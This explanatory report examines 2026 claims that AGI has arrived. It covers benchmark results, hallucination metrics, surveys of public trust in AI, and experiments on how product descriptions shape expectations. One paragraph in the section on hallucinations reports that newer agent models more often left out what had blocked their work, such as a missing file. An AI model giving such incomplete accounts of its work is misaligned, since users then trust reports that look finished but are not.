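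The companies' defenders can also argue that AGI arrived some time ago. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the language models of 2023 with ENIAC, the computer of 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could in principle run any program. Early language models were general in a similar way. They could attempt almost any task that someone could put into words, including tasks their makers had never thought of, though they did many of them badly. That would satisfy the researchers who took up the term "AGI" in reaction to single-task programs, but not Minsky, who also expected a machine to be able to grease a car. Even if the argument is right, users still need to check the models' work, as they would have needed to check ENIAC's.

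### From test scores to general intelligence

ARC Prize calls Astra's result a major milestone but declined to call the model AGI, which it defines as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games in its test have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move always has the same effect, unlike in much of life. ARC Prize said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI, so it did not change its standard after Astra did well.

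The 99.9% score also depends on the software around the model, known as a harness, which controls what the model can use and what information it retains between requests. ARC Prize's standard harness is the same for every company, and the model carries forward only the notes it saves. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests.

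Many news outlets compared the 99.9% with the 7.8% scored by the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had used the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this and acknowledged that TNW had made the same mistake. With the standard harness for both models, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large increase. The harness probably matters less to users than TNW's headline suggests, because any developer can use its features and ChatGPT users get a model with software already around it. But ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, and Astra fell well short of solving all of them that way.

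Toby Walsh told Information Age that he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He may well be right, and one such failure would disprove the claim that Astra matches every human mental ability. But Brockman had said only that it was reasonable to feel that we are in the AGI era.

Rebecca Johnson makes the more basic objection that a high score on a test shows that a system does well on that test, but cannot by itself show that the system belongs to a different category of intelligence. She thinks no result could currently settle the question, because nobody has a stable definition of AGI to measure against.

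She is right about the category, but scores can still be good evidence about other tasks. Todd had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, as in FrontierMath, and having new ideas. But the systems that mastered the known problems solved open ones within months. Success on the test carried over to real mathematics, but users still need to know how far it carries over to their own work.

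### Success rates on realistic work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how often coding agents completed, without help, the research tasks that OpenAI's own staff gave them. In October the agents finished an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success varied widely with the kind of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at watching for problems while a model was being trained, and 25% of the time at writing code for the software that runs a finished model for its users.

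These are real tasks, so the figures are more useful than most benchmark scores, but a success rate that doubles in seven months may soon be out of date. The 46% also probably understates how much the agents help, because an agent that fails on its own may succeed after a hint. But the people giving the instructions build these systems for a living. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that some were using up to $23,000 of AI a day. An accountant with a monthly subscription may get worse results than they did.

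Astra's scores at launch vary almost as widely. The table gives a selection from OpenAI's launch page, with GPT-5.6 Sol for comparison.

| Test | OpenAI's heading | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Academic | 97.6% | 83.0% |
| GPQA Diamond | Academic | 96.0% | 94.6% |
| BenchCAD | Professional | 95.9% | 83.3% |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Academic | 64.6% | 22.4% |
| LifeSciBench | Science and health | 60.3% | 59.9% |
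| Agents' Last Exam | Computer use | 59.3% | 53.6% |
| AutomationBench | Professional | 41.4% | 18.1% |
| Internal data science tasks | Professional | 40.9% | 30.5% |
| GeneBench Pro | Science and health | 37.1% | 32.3% |

The tests differ in difficulty, so Astra's 37.1% on GeneBench Pro doesn't mean that it is worse at genetics than at mathematics. If specialists would score 30%, then 37.1% is excellent. Without specialists' scores, readers can't tell from the table whether Astra is an expert in genetics.

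OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer tasks, gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, so Astra's score of 72.6% does not mean that it completed nearly three quarters of them. OpenAI also used only the tasks that work without internet access. Partial credit is a sensible way to measure progress in research, but a person who asks an agent to submit a visa application gets very little from one that fills in only the first four pages.

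Cybersecurity offers a rare chance to compare a model's performance on old and new problems. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because these flaws might have appeared in the model's training data, OpenAI built a second version using flaws from the previous three months, and Astra's score fell to 39%. The newer flaws may be harder, so prior exposure may not explain the whole drop. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that a model with a perfect score on old flaws would perform perfectly on new ones.

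OpenAI says its published scores are the highest achieved at any effort setting, and that ChatGPT's output may differ slightly. Users may also be talking to a smaller model. Later in September, OpenAI released smaller, cheaper models for everyday work, and its *Introducing GPT-6 Sol and Luna* still recommends Astra for the most demanding projects.

### GPT-5's first week

The best-known case of the public testing a claim of expertise is the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI told users they now had an expert in anything, and within hours people were posting its mistakes. GPT-5 kept answering that "blueberry" has three b's. When asked for a labelled map of the United States, ChatGPT produced one with invented state names, but an image generator had drawn it, so the map was poor evidence about GPT-5's knowledge of geography.

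Part of the trouble was a component called a router. GPT-5 in ChatGPT was several models, including a fast one and a slower one that worked through a problem before answering, and the router chose between them for each question. Altman said the day after the launch that the router had not been working for part of the previous day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber". The choice of model affected accuracy. According to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, which describes the model's tests and risks, 11.6% of the fast model's answers to typical ChatGPT questions had at least one major factual error, compared with 4.8% of the slower model's.

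The router is why some people got worse answers than OpenAI intended, but it is a weaker defence of Altman's claim. He had promised an expert "on demand", and users could not know which model was answering or that they might need the other one.

Later models no longer make many of the errors that people mocked. De Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, notes that models can now count the r's in "strawberry", a similar test that earlier systems failed. A year earlier, he had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. By August 2026, AI agents held five of the top ten places in a large forecasting tournament. De Neufville works with a company that makes such agents, but the tournament's rankings are public.

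### Why an average hides the failures

Uneven capability means strong performance on some tasks and failure on others that look equally easy, or easier, to people. The blueberry error shows how it can arise. A language model receives text in chunks that often contain several letters, so it doesn't have direct access to a word's spelling as a reader does. GPT-5 could easily summarise a contract, which is hard for a child, but had trouble counting letters, which a child can do easily. Tasks rank differently in difficulty for the model than for people, so users can't tell from its success at a hard task which easy ones it will fail.

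An average hides this unevenness. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Its average is about 60%, which is more than 20 percentage points from each score. The tests come from the same foundation and have similar names, and people can solve every game in the third. A buyer who saw only the first two scores would probably have expected about 70% on the third.

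A model that scored 60% on every test would have the same average as Inkling, but its users would soon learn to check everything. Inkling's users might reasonably stop checking after a run of good answers and then move on to a task where it nearly always fails. An uneven system can be more useful than an even one, but only for people who know where it is weak.

Long tasks make the problem worse. An agent that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 60% of the time, if its mistakes are independent and it never catches them. Real agents catch some of their mistakes, so they often do better than this. But a single weak step, such as reading a badly scanned receipt, can still spoil otherwise good work.

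### Tasks that a computer can check

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, think the unevenness follows a pattern, with a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and performance on open-ended ones. This is plausible given how companies train models. A company can let a model attempt a problem thousands of times and reward the attempts that succeed, which works best when a computer can recognise success. A computer can check whether a program passes its tests, but it can't so easily check whether a letter to a grieving client is tactful.

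To test the idea, the three researchers asked agents to do open-ended AI research and write papers about it. Expert reviewers rejected the papers, a verdict Kapoor and colleagues call unambiguous. They describe the findings as first results and plan to repeat the test as models improve.

The year's proofs fit the pattern, even though solving a problem that mathematicians have failed to solve for a century sounds as open-ended as any task. A proof is hard to find, but a computer can easily check one written in a language like Lean. Forecasting is harder to fit to the pattern, because agents are now about as good as skilled people at political forecasts, which nobody can verify on the day they are made. But every forecast can eventually be checked against events, which gives developers something to train on.

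If the gap is real, it affects ordinary users more than the headline results suggest. Benchmarks favour questions with definite answers because those are easy to mark. People also ask chatbots whether to accept a job offer or how to talk to a teenager, and a score of 97.6% in mathematics is very weak evidence of the quality of that advice.

### How often do the models make things up?

A model has no single hallucination rate, and the published figures for Astra differ by a factor of twelve because they measure different things.

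OpenAI reports a figure of 4.2% for Astra on what it calls an internal hallucination benchmark, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The launch page also says that Astra is three times less likely than Sol to misrepresent its own capabilities in one evaluation. The ratio is about the same, so the 4.2% probably counts false statements that the model makes about itself, such as claiming to have opened a file it can't open. If so, it doesn't measure how often Astra gets a drug dose or a date wrong. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford looked for the method in the system card and found "barely any details about the evaluation", not even the number of test items. The figure also temporarily changed to 2% on launch day, according to TNW's report on a comparison of archived pages by Fortune.

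The testing firm Artificial Analysis puts Astra's hallucination rate at 51% on the firm's own knowledge benchmark, down from 92% for the previous model. As the firm usually defines it, the rate covers only the questions a model didn't get right, and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. If a model gets 80 questions out of 100 right, answers ten wrongly and declines the other ten, its hallucination rate is 50%, though only ten of its 100 responses were false. The measure is a good test of how well a model detects its own uncertainty. Astra's score means that it still answers wrongly on about half of the questions it doesn't get right, not that half of all its answers are false.

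OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) uses a third method, reporting how the model performs in cases that users flagged. These cases have the advantage of coming from real conversations. But something had probably already gone wrong in them, so an error rate based on them should be higher than the rate in everyday use. They also leave out errors that users didn't notice, which may be the most harmful ones.

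The GPT-5 system card reports the share of typical answers that contain a major factual error, which is closer to what most users would want to know. But that share is an average over easy and hard questions, and someone asking about an unusual medical condition could see errors much more often.

Agents create an equivalent problem when they give a false or incomplete account of their work. In November, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* disclosed that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention what had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who gets a report that looks finished from such an agent has no reason to suspect that it never read one of the sources.

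### Judging the four kinds of claim

"AGI has arrived" is true if AGI means a system that can attempt almost any mental task, but in that sense it was already true before Astra. It is not true by the stricter definition in OpenAI's charter, as far as public evidence shows, because OpenAI's agents were completing fewer than half of the company's own medium-length research tasks unaided. Todd, who thinks people have underestimated AI, agrees that it has had no large effect on employment so far. A listener can't tell which definition Huang and Brockman meant.

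The claim that AGI is near has held up better than most critics expected. Company leaders have predicted measurable milestones somewhat too early, while nearly everyone else has predicted them too late. It would now be unreasonable to dismiss the leaders' forecasts as sales talk, but their forecasting record on mathematics and revenue is only indirect evidence about AGI.

Claims that a product is an expert on everything, or can do anything, are false as worded. "Ph.D-level expert in anything" was false of GPT-5. "Anything you can do on a computer, Astra can do for you" is closer to the truth than it would have been in 2025, but Astra's scores on Agents' Last Exam and AutomationBench show that it can't do many computer tasks reliably. These claims are also the most likely to hurt users, because they imply that there are no weak areas to look out for.

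Claims that a system can do a named task are mostly accurate if "can" means "has done so at least once". OpenAI illustrated several of its claims about Astra with edited clips of demonstration runs, which show that Astra has done those tasks at least once. Claims that compare Astra with other models are more mixed. OpenAI's own table supports Altman's "best model in the world" for computer use, where Astra leads. But the same table puts Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 ahead on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many fields, by 65.0% to 57.2%. Fable 5.1 also beat Astra on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, 70 to 67. A user who wants a tax return done also needs to know how many returns out of a hundred Astra gets right, and that figure is missing.

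## What do people think AI systems can do?

No poll since Astra's launch on 3 September 2026 appears to have asked people whether AGI exists. That autumn's national polls mainly covered AI's dangers and the pace of its development, so they are only indirect evidence of what people think the systems can do. On 30 September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of Americans were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Most also worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). People with these fears must believe that AI could become very capable, but they may still think today's chatbots are unreliable. So may those who expect big benefits from AI, as described in YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly*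 (2026), and the 64% who thought in October that AI was developing too fast, as reported by Ortutay and Sanders (2026) in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*.

The YouGov poll *Do you think AI will be able to solve math problems* (2026) came closer to the subject. On 21 November, YouGov asked Americans whether AI would be able to solve problems "that the best human mathematicians can't". *After Math* (De Toffoli and Duede, 2026) recounts that OpenAI had announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, on 8 September. So people who answered no were denying something that had already happened, and those who answered yes may have been making a prediction or remembering the news.

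### Is AI better than a professor?

The most detailed recent figures on ability come from YouGov's *Do Americans think AI is smarter than Donald Trump?*, a survey of 1,110 US adult citizens on 16–20 July 2026, about six weeks before Astra. In it, 33% thought AI could currently think better than the average person, 29% thought it was worse, and 25% thought the two were about the same. The results were similar for the average college professor (30% better, 29% worse). But the share who thought AI better exceeded the share who thought it worse by 27 points for high school students and by 45 points for toddlers.

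Altman had compared GPT-3 to a high school student and GPT-5 to an expert with a doctorate. A year later, the public on average placed AI above a high school student and roughly level with a professor, which is close to what he said. But nearly a third of Americans thought AI was worse at thinking than a professor, so they had evidently not accepted his description.

Many respondents must also have been giving their opinion of the presidents they were asked about, rather than of AI. In the same survey, 52% said that AI was better at thinking than Donald Trump and 19% said it was worse, and Democrats were more likely than Republicans to put AI ahead of him. The figures for Joe Biden were almost the same.

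YouGov's questions about kinds of thinking are less open to this problem. On questions that require factual knowledge, 44% of respondents thought AI was better than people and 18% thought it was worse. On complex reasoning, 33% thought it was better and 28% worse, and on creativity, 25% thought it was better and 37% worse. The public is probably right about facts, since no person knows as much as a large language model. But inventing facts is the best-known fault of these systems, and they have improved most at complex reasoning, at least in mathematics. A user who relies on a chatbot for facts and does her own reasoning may sometimes be better off doing the reverse.

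In an earlier survey, *Artificial Intelligence*, YouGov asked 1,122 Americans how capable AI is now at different jobs "compared to people who do these things professionally". The interviews ran from 8 to 11 August 2025, beginning the day after OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it promoted as an expert in anything.

| Task | AI better | About equal | AI worse | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 23% | 22% | 12% |
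| Creating software | 29% | 24% | 27% | 20% |
| Conducting scientific research | 24% | 20% | 39% | 17% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 21% | 43% | 17% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 15% | 54% | 14% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 14% | 58% | 17% |

Nearly two thirds of people that week thought AI was at least as good as professional translators, but only a quarter thought it was at least as good as therapists, so few can have believed it matched experts in every field. People seem to expect AI's abilities to vary between fields, which is reasonable. These figures don't measure whether people also expect them to vary within a field, where a system may draft a good contract and then misread a date.

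### Trust depends on the question

Polls about trust appear to contradict one another. For Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which has the same title as the September poll, interviewers spoke to 1,397 adults by telephone on 19–23 March. Asked how much of the time they thought they could "trust the information generated by AI", only 3% chose "almost all of the time" and 18% "most of the time", while 49% chose "only some of the time" and 27% "hardly ever". About a week later, 47% of the 1,099 people in YouGov's *AI* (2026) said they trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to provide accurate information.

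The share of people who trust AI can't have doubled in a week. YouGov interviews volunteers online, which may explain part of the gap between its result and Quinnipiac's, but the difference in wording probably matters more. Someone who trusts a chatbot about recipes but checks what it says about medicines could honestly answer "only some of the time" to Quinnipiac and "a fair amount" to YouGov. Neither answer would show that her habits are sensible.

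Americans usually split about evenly when the questions are worded more mildly. For its *AI Adoption Report* (2026), NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked 1,090 adults in November 2025, "In general, how much do you trust the information provided by AI?" Half had at least some trust, but only 5% had a lot. In a survey of 1,036 adults that NORC ran with the Associated Press between 29 July and 10 August 2026, 49% had little or no confidence in the accuracy of what they got from chatbots or AI search results, though AP-NORC (2026) notes that confidence had risen somewhat since 2024. In the same survey, 46% thought AI would make complicated information easier to understand, so a fair number of people expect AI to explain things well without being sure that it gets them right.

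Quinnipiac's figures, by contrast, hardly changed. Quinnipiac University Poll (2025) found in April that 22% trusted AI's information most or almost all of the time, compared with 21% in March 2026. Between the two surveys, OpenAI promised everyone an expert, and the models became much better. Neither seems to have had much effect on this measure, though its four broad answer categories could hide sizable changes in trust.

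Polls that find low trust in AI also don't establish that people think it performs badly. In March, Quinnipiac asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, only 3% would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both and 14% preferred a human alone. People may want somebody who can explain the result or answer for a mistake.

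A more basic weakness of all these questions is that an answer such as "some trust" can't be compared with any error rate, which makes it hard to judge whether users are misled. A pollster could instead ask people how many of GPT-5's answers in a hundred they think contain a major factual error, and compare the replies with the rates in OpenAI's system card.

### How people think a chatbot produces its answers

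In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and Tavern Research surveyed 2,301 American adults about how AI works, then released the data. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, reanalysed them. Nearly everyone (86%) knew that chatbots write and answer questions in text. But when the survey asked what a chatbot is doing when it answers, the replies were:

- 45% said it looks up the exact answer in a database.
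- 28% said it guesses which words should come next, based on patterns it has learned.
- 21% said it follows a script of responses written in advance.
- 6% said a person in the background writes the answer.

The survey counted the second reply as correct. Only about half of respondents (51%) knew that "hallucination" means the AI makes something up. Another 21% took the word more literally and thought it meant the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant the AI was overwhelmed by too many questions.

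Mishra thinks the database idea may lead people to trust chatbots too much, because they would expect a system that looks up verified facts to rarely be wrong. That is plausible, but the survey did not test it, and the trust polls give some reason for doubt. If 45% of Americans think a chatbot retrieves exact answers and only about a fifth trust its information most of the time, many of them must either expect the database to be unreliable or not connect the two ideas. The reply counted as wrong has also become more accurate. In April 2025 the computer scientist Brian O'Neill commented on Quinnipiac's results that chatbots "are text generators, not search engines", but many now search the web before answering. Someone who has watched a chatbot do this and list its sources has a decent reason to say that it looks things up, though they would be wrong to assume that its text must match those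 sources.

The correct reply can also mislead people. Someone who learns that a chatbot guesses the next word might reasonably conclude that it could never prove a theorem, but in 2026 that would have been badly wrong. A user who knows how a system produces text knows that it can invent things, but not how often or on which subjects.

A larger survey found that people overrate their own understanding. Researchers led by Rutgers University questioned 5,154 adults online between 5 July and 1 August 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports that 59% said they understood the basics of how AI works, up from 50% in late 2024. When respondents marked 12 statements about AI as accurate or inaccurate, their average score was 48%, no better than the 50% or so expected from random guessing. Some may have had real knowledge that was offset by confident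 mistakes.

CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, based on interviews in the United States and India, found that people had no clear vocabulary for what chatbots do and so used words such as "thinking" and "reading". This is weak evidence of what they believe, because people also say that a thermostat "thinks" the room is cold. But people who can describe a chatbot only in human terms may easily apply their other expectations of humans to it.

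### From one answer to the next

People also form beliefs about an AI system by asking it a few questions and generalising from the answers. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people generalise in this way. Participants recruited online estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers did not name the model, so its reputation couldn't affect the estimates. They collected 18,972 pairs of estimates, with questions from 79 kinds of task, including law, literature and logic puzzles.

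For most pairs of questions picked at random, people did not change their estimate. They generalised when two questions seemed related, and did so consistently enough for a small language model to predict it. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that had not, the model correctly identified which was which about 81% of the time.

Inferring one ability from another works well for judging people. Someone who can do college physics can nearly always do primary school arithmetic, though we can't tell from this whether she knows Japanese literature. Such inferences are less reliable for AI systems because their abilities are uneven. Llama 2, an older Meta model, correctly answered a question about how households divide extra income between spending and saving. People who saw this became more confident that it could do a line of simple arithmetic, but it got the arithmetic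 wrong. In another case, it kept track of three football players as they swapped positions, then failed on an almost identical problem.

Vafa and colleagues give an example in which this makes a more capable model worse to use. One model can do only arithmetic. The more capable model can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is usually easier.

Suppose a student has 30 problems, ten of each kind. She tries the first model, soon sees that it can only do arithmetic, and gives it those ten problems. It answers all ten correctly, and she does the other 20 herself. She watches the second model solve a hard multivariable calculus problem and concludes that it can do any mathematics. She gives it all 30 problems and gets 20 right answers and ten wrong ones that she doesn't check.

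Whether she is worse off depends on how much harm a mistake does. If a right answer gains her one point and an unnoticed wrong answer loses her *c* points, the first model earns her 10 points and the second earns her 20 − 10*c*. The second is worse when *c* is greater than 1, meaning that a wrong answer does more harm than a right answer does good. On a practice sheet *c* may be close to zero, but for the dose of a medicine it is very large. By the same reasoning, she should rely on a model only if its chance of being right is above *c*/(1 + *c*), which is 50% when *c* is 1 and 99% when *c* is 99.

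The researchers used thresholds like these to score how well people's expectations matched the actual answers of eight models. GPT-4, the strongest model, scored best at the 50% threshold but worst at 99%, where its score of 0.379 was just below the 0.392 of Alpaca, a much weaker model. The researchers concluded that larger models can give people false confidence.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubted the model on questions it then got wrong. The two scores imply that people gave both models a little over a 60% chance of answering such questions correctly, so they were substantially overconfident, but almost equally so about the strong model and the weak one. The expectations also came from a statistical model of the survey answers, not from people who had used GPT-4 or Alpaca, and each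 was based on a single earlier answer, whereas someone who has used a chatbot every day for a year has seen thousands. AI systems have also changed greatly since 2024, although a model can still do very well on two related tests and fail a third, as Inkling did on the three ARC-AGI tests.

The study also helps explain why people underrate AI. The researchers estimated that a wrong answer had a 46% chance of changing someone's expectations about another question, compared with 32% for a right answer. A person who saw GPT-5 make the error of counting three b's in "blueberry" might decide that it could not be trusted with a contract and never try it, even though miscounting letters doesn't show that it would handle a contract badly.

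### Users and non-users

Frequent users of AI think much better of it than other people do. In NORC's survey, 80% of those who used AI every day in their personal lives trusted its information some or a lot, compared with 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who had never used it. YouGov found the same pattern in July in views of AI's factual knowledge, complex reasoning and creativity. *Close encounters of the AI kind* (Rainie, 2025) reports that 49% of Americans who used large language models thought the models were smarter than themselves.

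But use doesn't seem to teach people much about how the systems work. In the Searchlight data, 27% of regular users chose the correct account of how a chatbot answers, compared with 28% of the whole sample. Another 44% of regular users chose the database explanation. Users were slightly less likely than non-users to know what a hallucination is (49% against 52%), a difference small enough to be chance. Rutgers found that 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, but they scored 49% on the quiz, one point above the overall average.

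These quizzes test whether people know how AI works, but people can use it well without knowing that. Daily users may have learned which tasks their chatbot does badly, which would be more useful to them, but neither survey measured this. The gap in trust therefore has at least two possible explanations. Users may trust AI too much because they are persuaded by its fluent answers, or non-users may trust it too little because they have missed several years of improvement. Both could be true of different people. Todd's review of forecasts gives some support to the second explanation, as it found that the general public had been among the groups that most underestimated AI progress.

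NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence, but people who already trust AI are also more likely to start using it, and a single survey can't separate the two effects. The group of users also keeps changing. Simon, Nielsen and Fletcher (2025) found in *Generative AI and news report 2025* that the share of people across six countries who had ever used a system such as ChatGPT rose from 40% to 61% in one year. If new users trust AI less than earlier users do, average trust among users could fall without anyone changing their mind.

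Whether people pay should also matter, because a free account may come with a smaller model or less use of the best one. Two people who disagree about what "ChatGPT" can do might both be right about the version they use. The surveys compare people by how often they use AI, but their published results don't seem to separate subscribers from non-subscribers. NORC found that trust rose with income, from 35% of people in households earning under $30,000 a year to 58% of those in households earning $100,000 or more. Richer people may be more likely to subscribe, but they also tend to have more education, which was associated with higher trust in the same survey.

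### Where the beliefs come from

The surveys don't record why respondents believe what they do about AI. A respondent who says that AI thinks better than a professor might have heard this from Altman or read it in a headline about him. She might also have got the idea from a chatbot that explained her blood test, or from films about clever computers she saw growing up, and she may not know which of these shaped her answer.

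In the September Quinnipiac poll, 74% of Americans had not so much trust, or none at all, in the leaders of AI companies, and only 3% had a lot. This makes it harder to believe that the companies' claims simply persuade people, who may discount what a speaker they distrust says. But people may also remember a claim after forgetting who made it, or first hear it from a colleague or newsreader they trust. Even someone who thinks Altman is promoting a product can assume that a product called an expert gets easy questions right.

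## Do the companies' words change what people believe?

Experiments, unlike surveys, can separate the effect of a company's claims from everything else people have heard about AI. Researchers randomly assign people different descriptions of a system, so any difference in what the groups then believe comes from the descriptions or from chance. Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, did this with real chatbots and then let people use them.

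### Good and bad descriptions of the same models

The 162 participants were Americans recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each used one of six language models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4 or GPT-5 from OpenAI, or one of three Claude models from Anthropic. The researchers used public rankings to sort each company's models into a bottom, middle and top tier. Before starting, participants read a page describing a model from the same company as the one they would use, but often from a different tier. The page gave the model's name, its release year and the date its training data ended. It also scored the model from 1 to 4 on reasoning, speed and creativity, and compared it with the company's other models.

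A third of the participants read about the model they went on to use. Another third were "oversold", for example by reading about GPT-5 and then using GPT-3.5. The rest were "undersold". The table shows how they rated the model before using it.

| Description | Usefulness and ease of use (1–5) | Intelligence (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated | 4.21 | 5.46 |
| Accurate | 4.05 | 5.33 |
| Understated | 3.96 | 4.79 |

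The oversold group rated the chatbot's intelligence 0.66 standard deviations higher than the undersold group did (Cohen's *d*). If we picked one person at random from each group, the person from the oversold group would give the higher rating about two times in three. The gap in perceived usefulness was smaller, at 0.43 standard deviations. So a page that takes a minute to read can change how intelligent people expect a chatbot to be.

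It is less clear that exaggeration raised expectations. On both scales, the oversold group's ratings were statistically indistinguishable from those of people who read an accurate page. The only clear difference from the accurate group was that the undersold group rated its models as less intelligent. With 54 people in each group, this asymmetry could easily be chance. If it is real, it matters a good deal, because the complaint about AI companies is that they claim too much. People may already expect so much from a chatbot that a more flattering description does little to raise their expectations, while a modest one lowers them. The study can't test this explanation because it had no group that read no description.

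The page was also much more like a specification sheet than a product launch, and it didn't call any model an expert or mention AGI. Some of the effect may have come from the names alone, since many people know that GPT-5 is newer than GPT-3.5. How often participants used chatbots made no detectable difference to the effect, but Morabito and colleagues didn't ask what participants already thought of the models named on the page.

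The results call for some caution because the researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and more comparisons make it likelier that one will look significant by luck. The intelligence gap (*p* = 0.0009) would still be significant after a standard correction for the six comparisons between groups, but the usefulness gap (*p* = 0.029) would not. The description of the procedure also lists the first ratings before the introductory page, and in that order the page couldn't have caused the intelligence gap. This is probably a mistake in the write-up, because the researchers say elsewhere that participants read the page first, and chance alone would produce an intelligence gap this large only about once in a thousand tries.

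### After three tasks

Participants then worked with their model on three tasks. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message applying for a sales job, and invented funny phrases to fit sets of letters, such as "Book Lovers Mourn Poor Films" for BLMPF. Each task took at least five minutes, and the best entry in each won $10.

Using the models brought the ratings closer together. Participants given inflated descriptions lowered their ratings, those given understated descriptions raised theirs, and those given accurate descriptions ended slightly less impressed than they began. The less accurate the description, the more the ratings moved. Morabito and colleagues conclude that a gap remained, and that even after using a model, people were still rating the way it had been described rather than the model itself.

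That conclusion is stronger than their published evidence supports. Their text and tables don't include the groups' average ratings after use or a test of whether the remaining gap is larger than chance would produce. The slogan also plays down the correction that took place within a single session.

But any gap that did remain is more impressive than it looks, because the oversold group generally had worse models, since nobody can be oversold on the best model or undersold on the worst. Two thirds of the oversold participants had a bottom-tier model, and two thirds of the undersold had a top-tier one. If experience had fully corrected their impressions, and people could tell good models from bad, the undersold group should have ended up rating their models higher.

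GPT-5 scored the quality of each participant's final entries. Each step up in model tier raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations, but the description of the assistant had no detectable effect.

Changes in participants' ratings were almost unrelated to the quality of their work. Ratings rose when a model exceeded expectations and when people felt more capable of doing the tasks with it, though "did it meet your expectations?" and "has your opinion of it gone up?" are arguably nearly the same question. The quality scores are also noisy. The scores GPT-5 gave agreed only weakly with those of human judges (a correlation of 0.30), though the judges agreed no better with one another. This noise could hide a real link between good work and good ratings, but the scores still showed the difference between the models.

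The descriptions may have changed how people worked, mainly on the letters task. Participants given a description that oversold the model sent more messages, and sent them faster. Their messages were shorter and more often bare commands such as "try again". Participants given a description that undersold the model wrote longer messages and more often built on its suggestions.

Oversold participants also handed in phrases closer to the model's wording. On a scale where 1 means identical, their similarity score was 0.32, against 0.17 for the undersold group and 0.15 for the group with accurate descriptions. The oversold group's weaker models probably don't explain this on their own. The accurate group was spread evenly over all the models and pages, so if only the model mattered, or only the page, its score would have been about halfway between the other two, near 0.25, rather than 0.15. Overselling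 may therefore have made people copy more, perhaps because they gave up on improving the output. The difference may also be luck, because the researchers tracked 17 kinds of behaviour on each of three tasks and some differences were bound to appear. On the job message, all three groups stayed close to the model's draft.

People can judge for themselves how well the model does on these tasks. Anyone can tell that "Boat Lamp Milk Pen Flower" isn't funny. Someone who asks a chatbot what a lease allows may never find out that the answer was wrong, so an inflated impression of the chatbot would probably last longer. The models tested are also old, and GPT-5 was the best of OpenAI's three. A newer model would fail less often on tasks this easy, so people might take longer to notice that a description of it was exaggerated.

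### Changing the verbs but not the claims

Some critics, including LaCroix and colleagues, think that describing AI in human terms inflates people's expectations of it. Hou, Hao and colleagues tested a version of this theory in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). They recruited Americans with no background in computer science through Prolific and kept the 815 who passed a reading test. Each person answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered more questions.

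Four of the groups read explanatory articles about either large language models or recommendation systems, the software that suggests products and videos. The researchers edited each set of articles into two versions. Where the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

| Subject | Human-like wording | Plain wording |
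|---|---|---|
| Large language models | 175 | 162 |
| Recommendation systems | 191 | 190 |

A fifth group, of 97 people, read unedited articles about the dangers of AI. The researchers wanted to know whether one reading session could change anyone's views at all.

The researchers measured 13 outcomes by asking participants who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it would match or replace doctors, teachers and other experts, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. For each outcome, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the results are under one hypothesis than under another. They treated a factor above 3 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong evidence.

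With both technologies combined, the results for 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, by factors of 3.8 to 9.2. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will teach as well as human teachers, was inconclusive. For language models alone, seven results favoured no difference and six were inconclusive. People who had read articles describing language models in human-like terms also didn't use more human-like language when they described a conversation with a chatbot.

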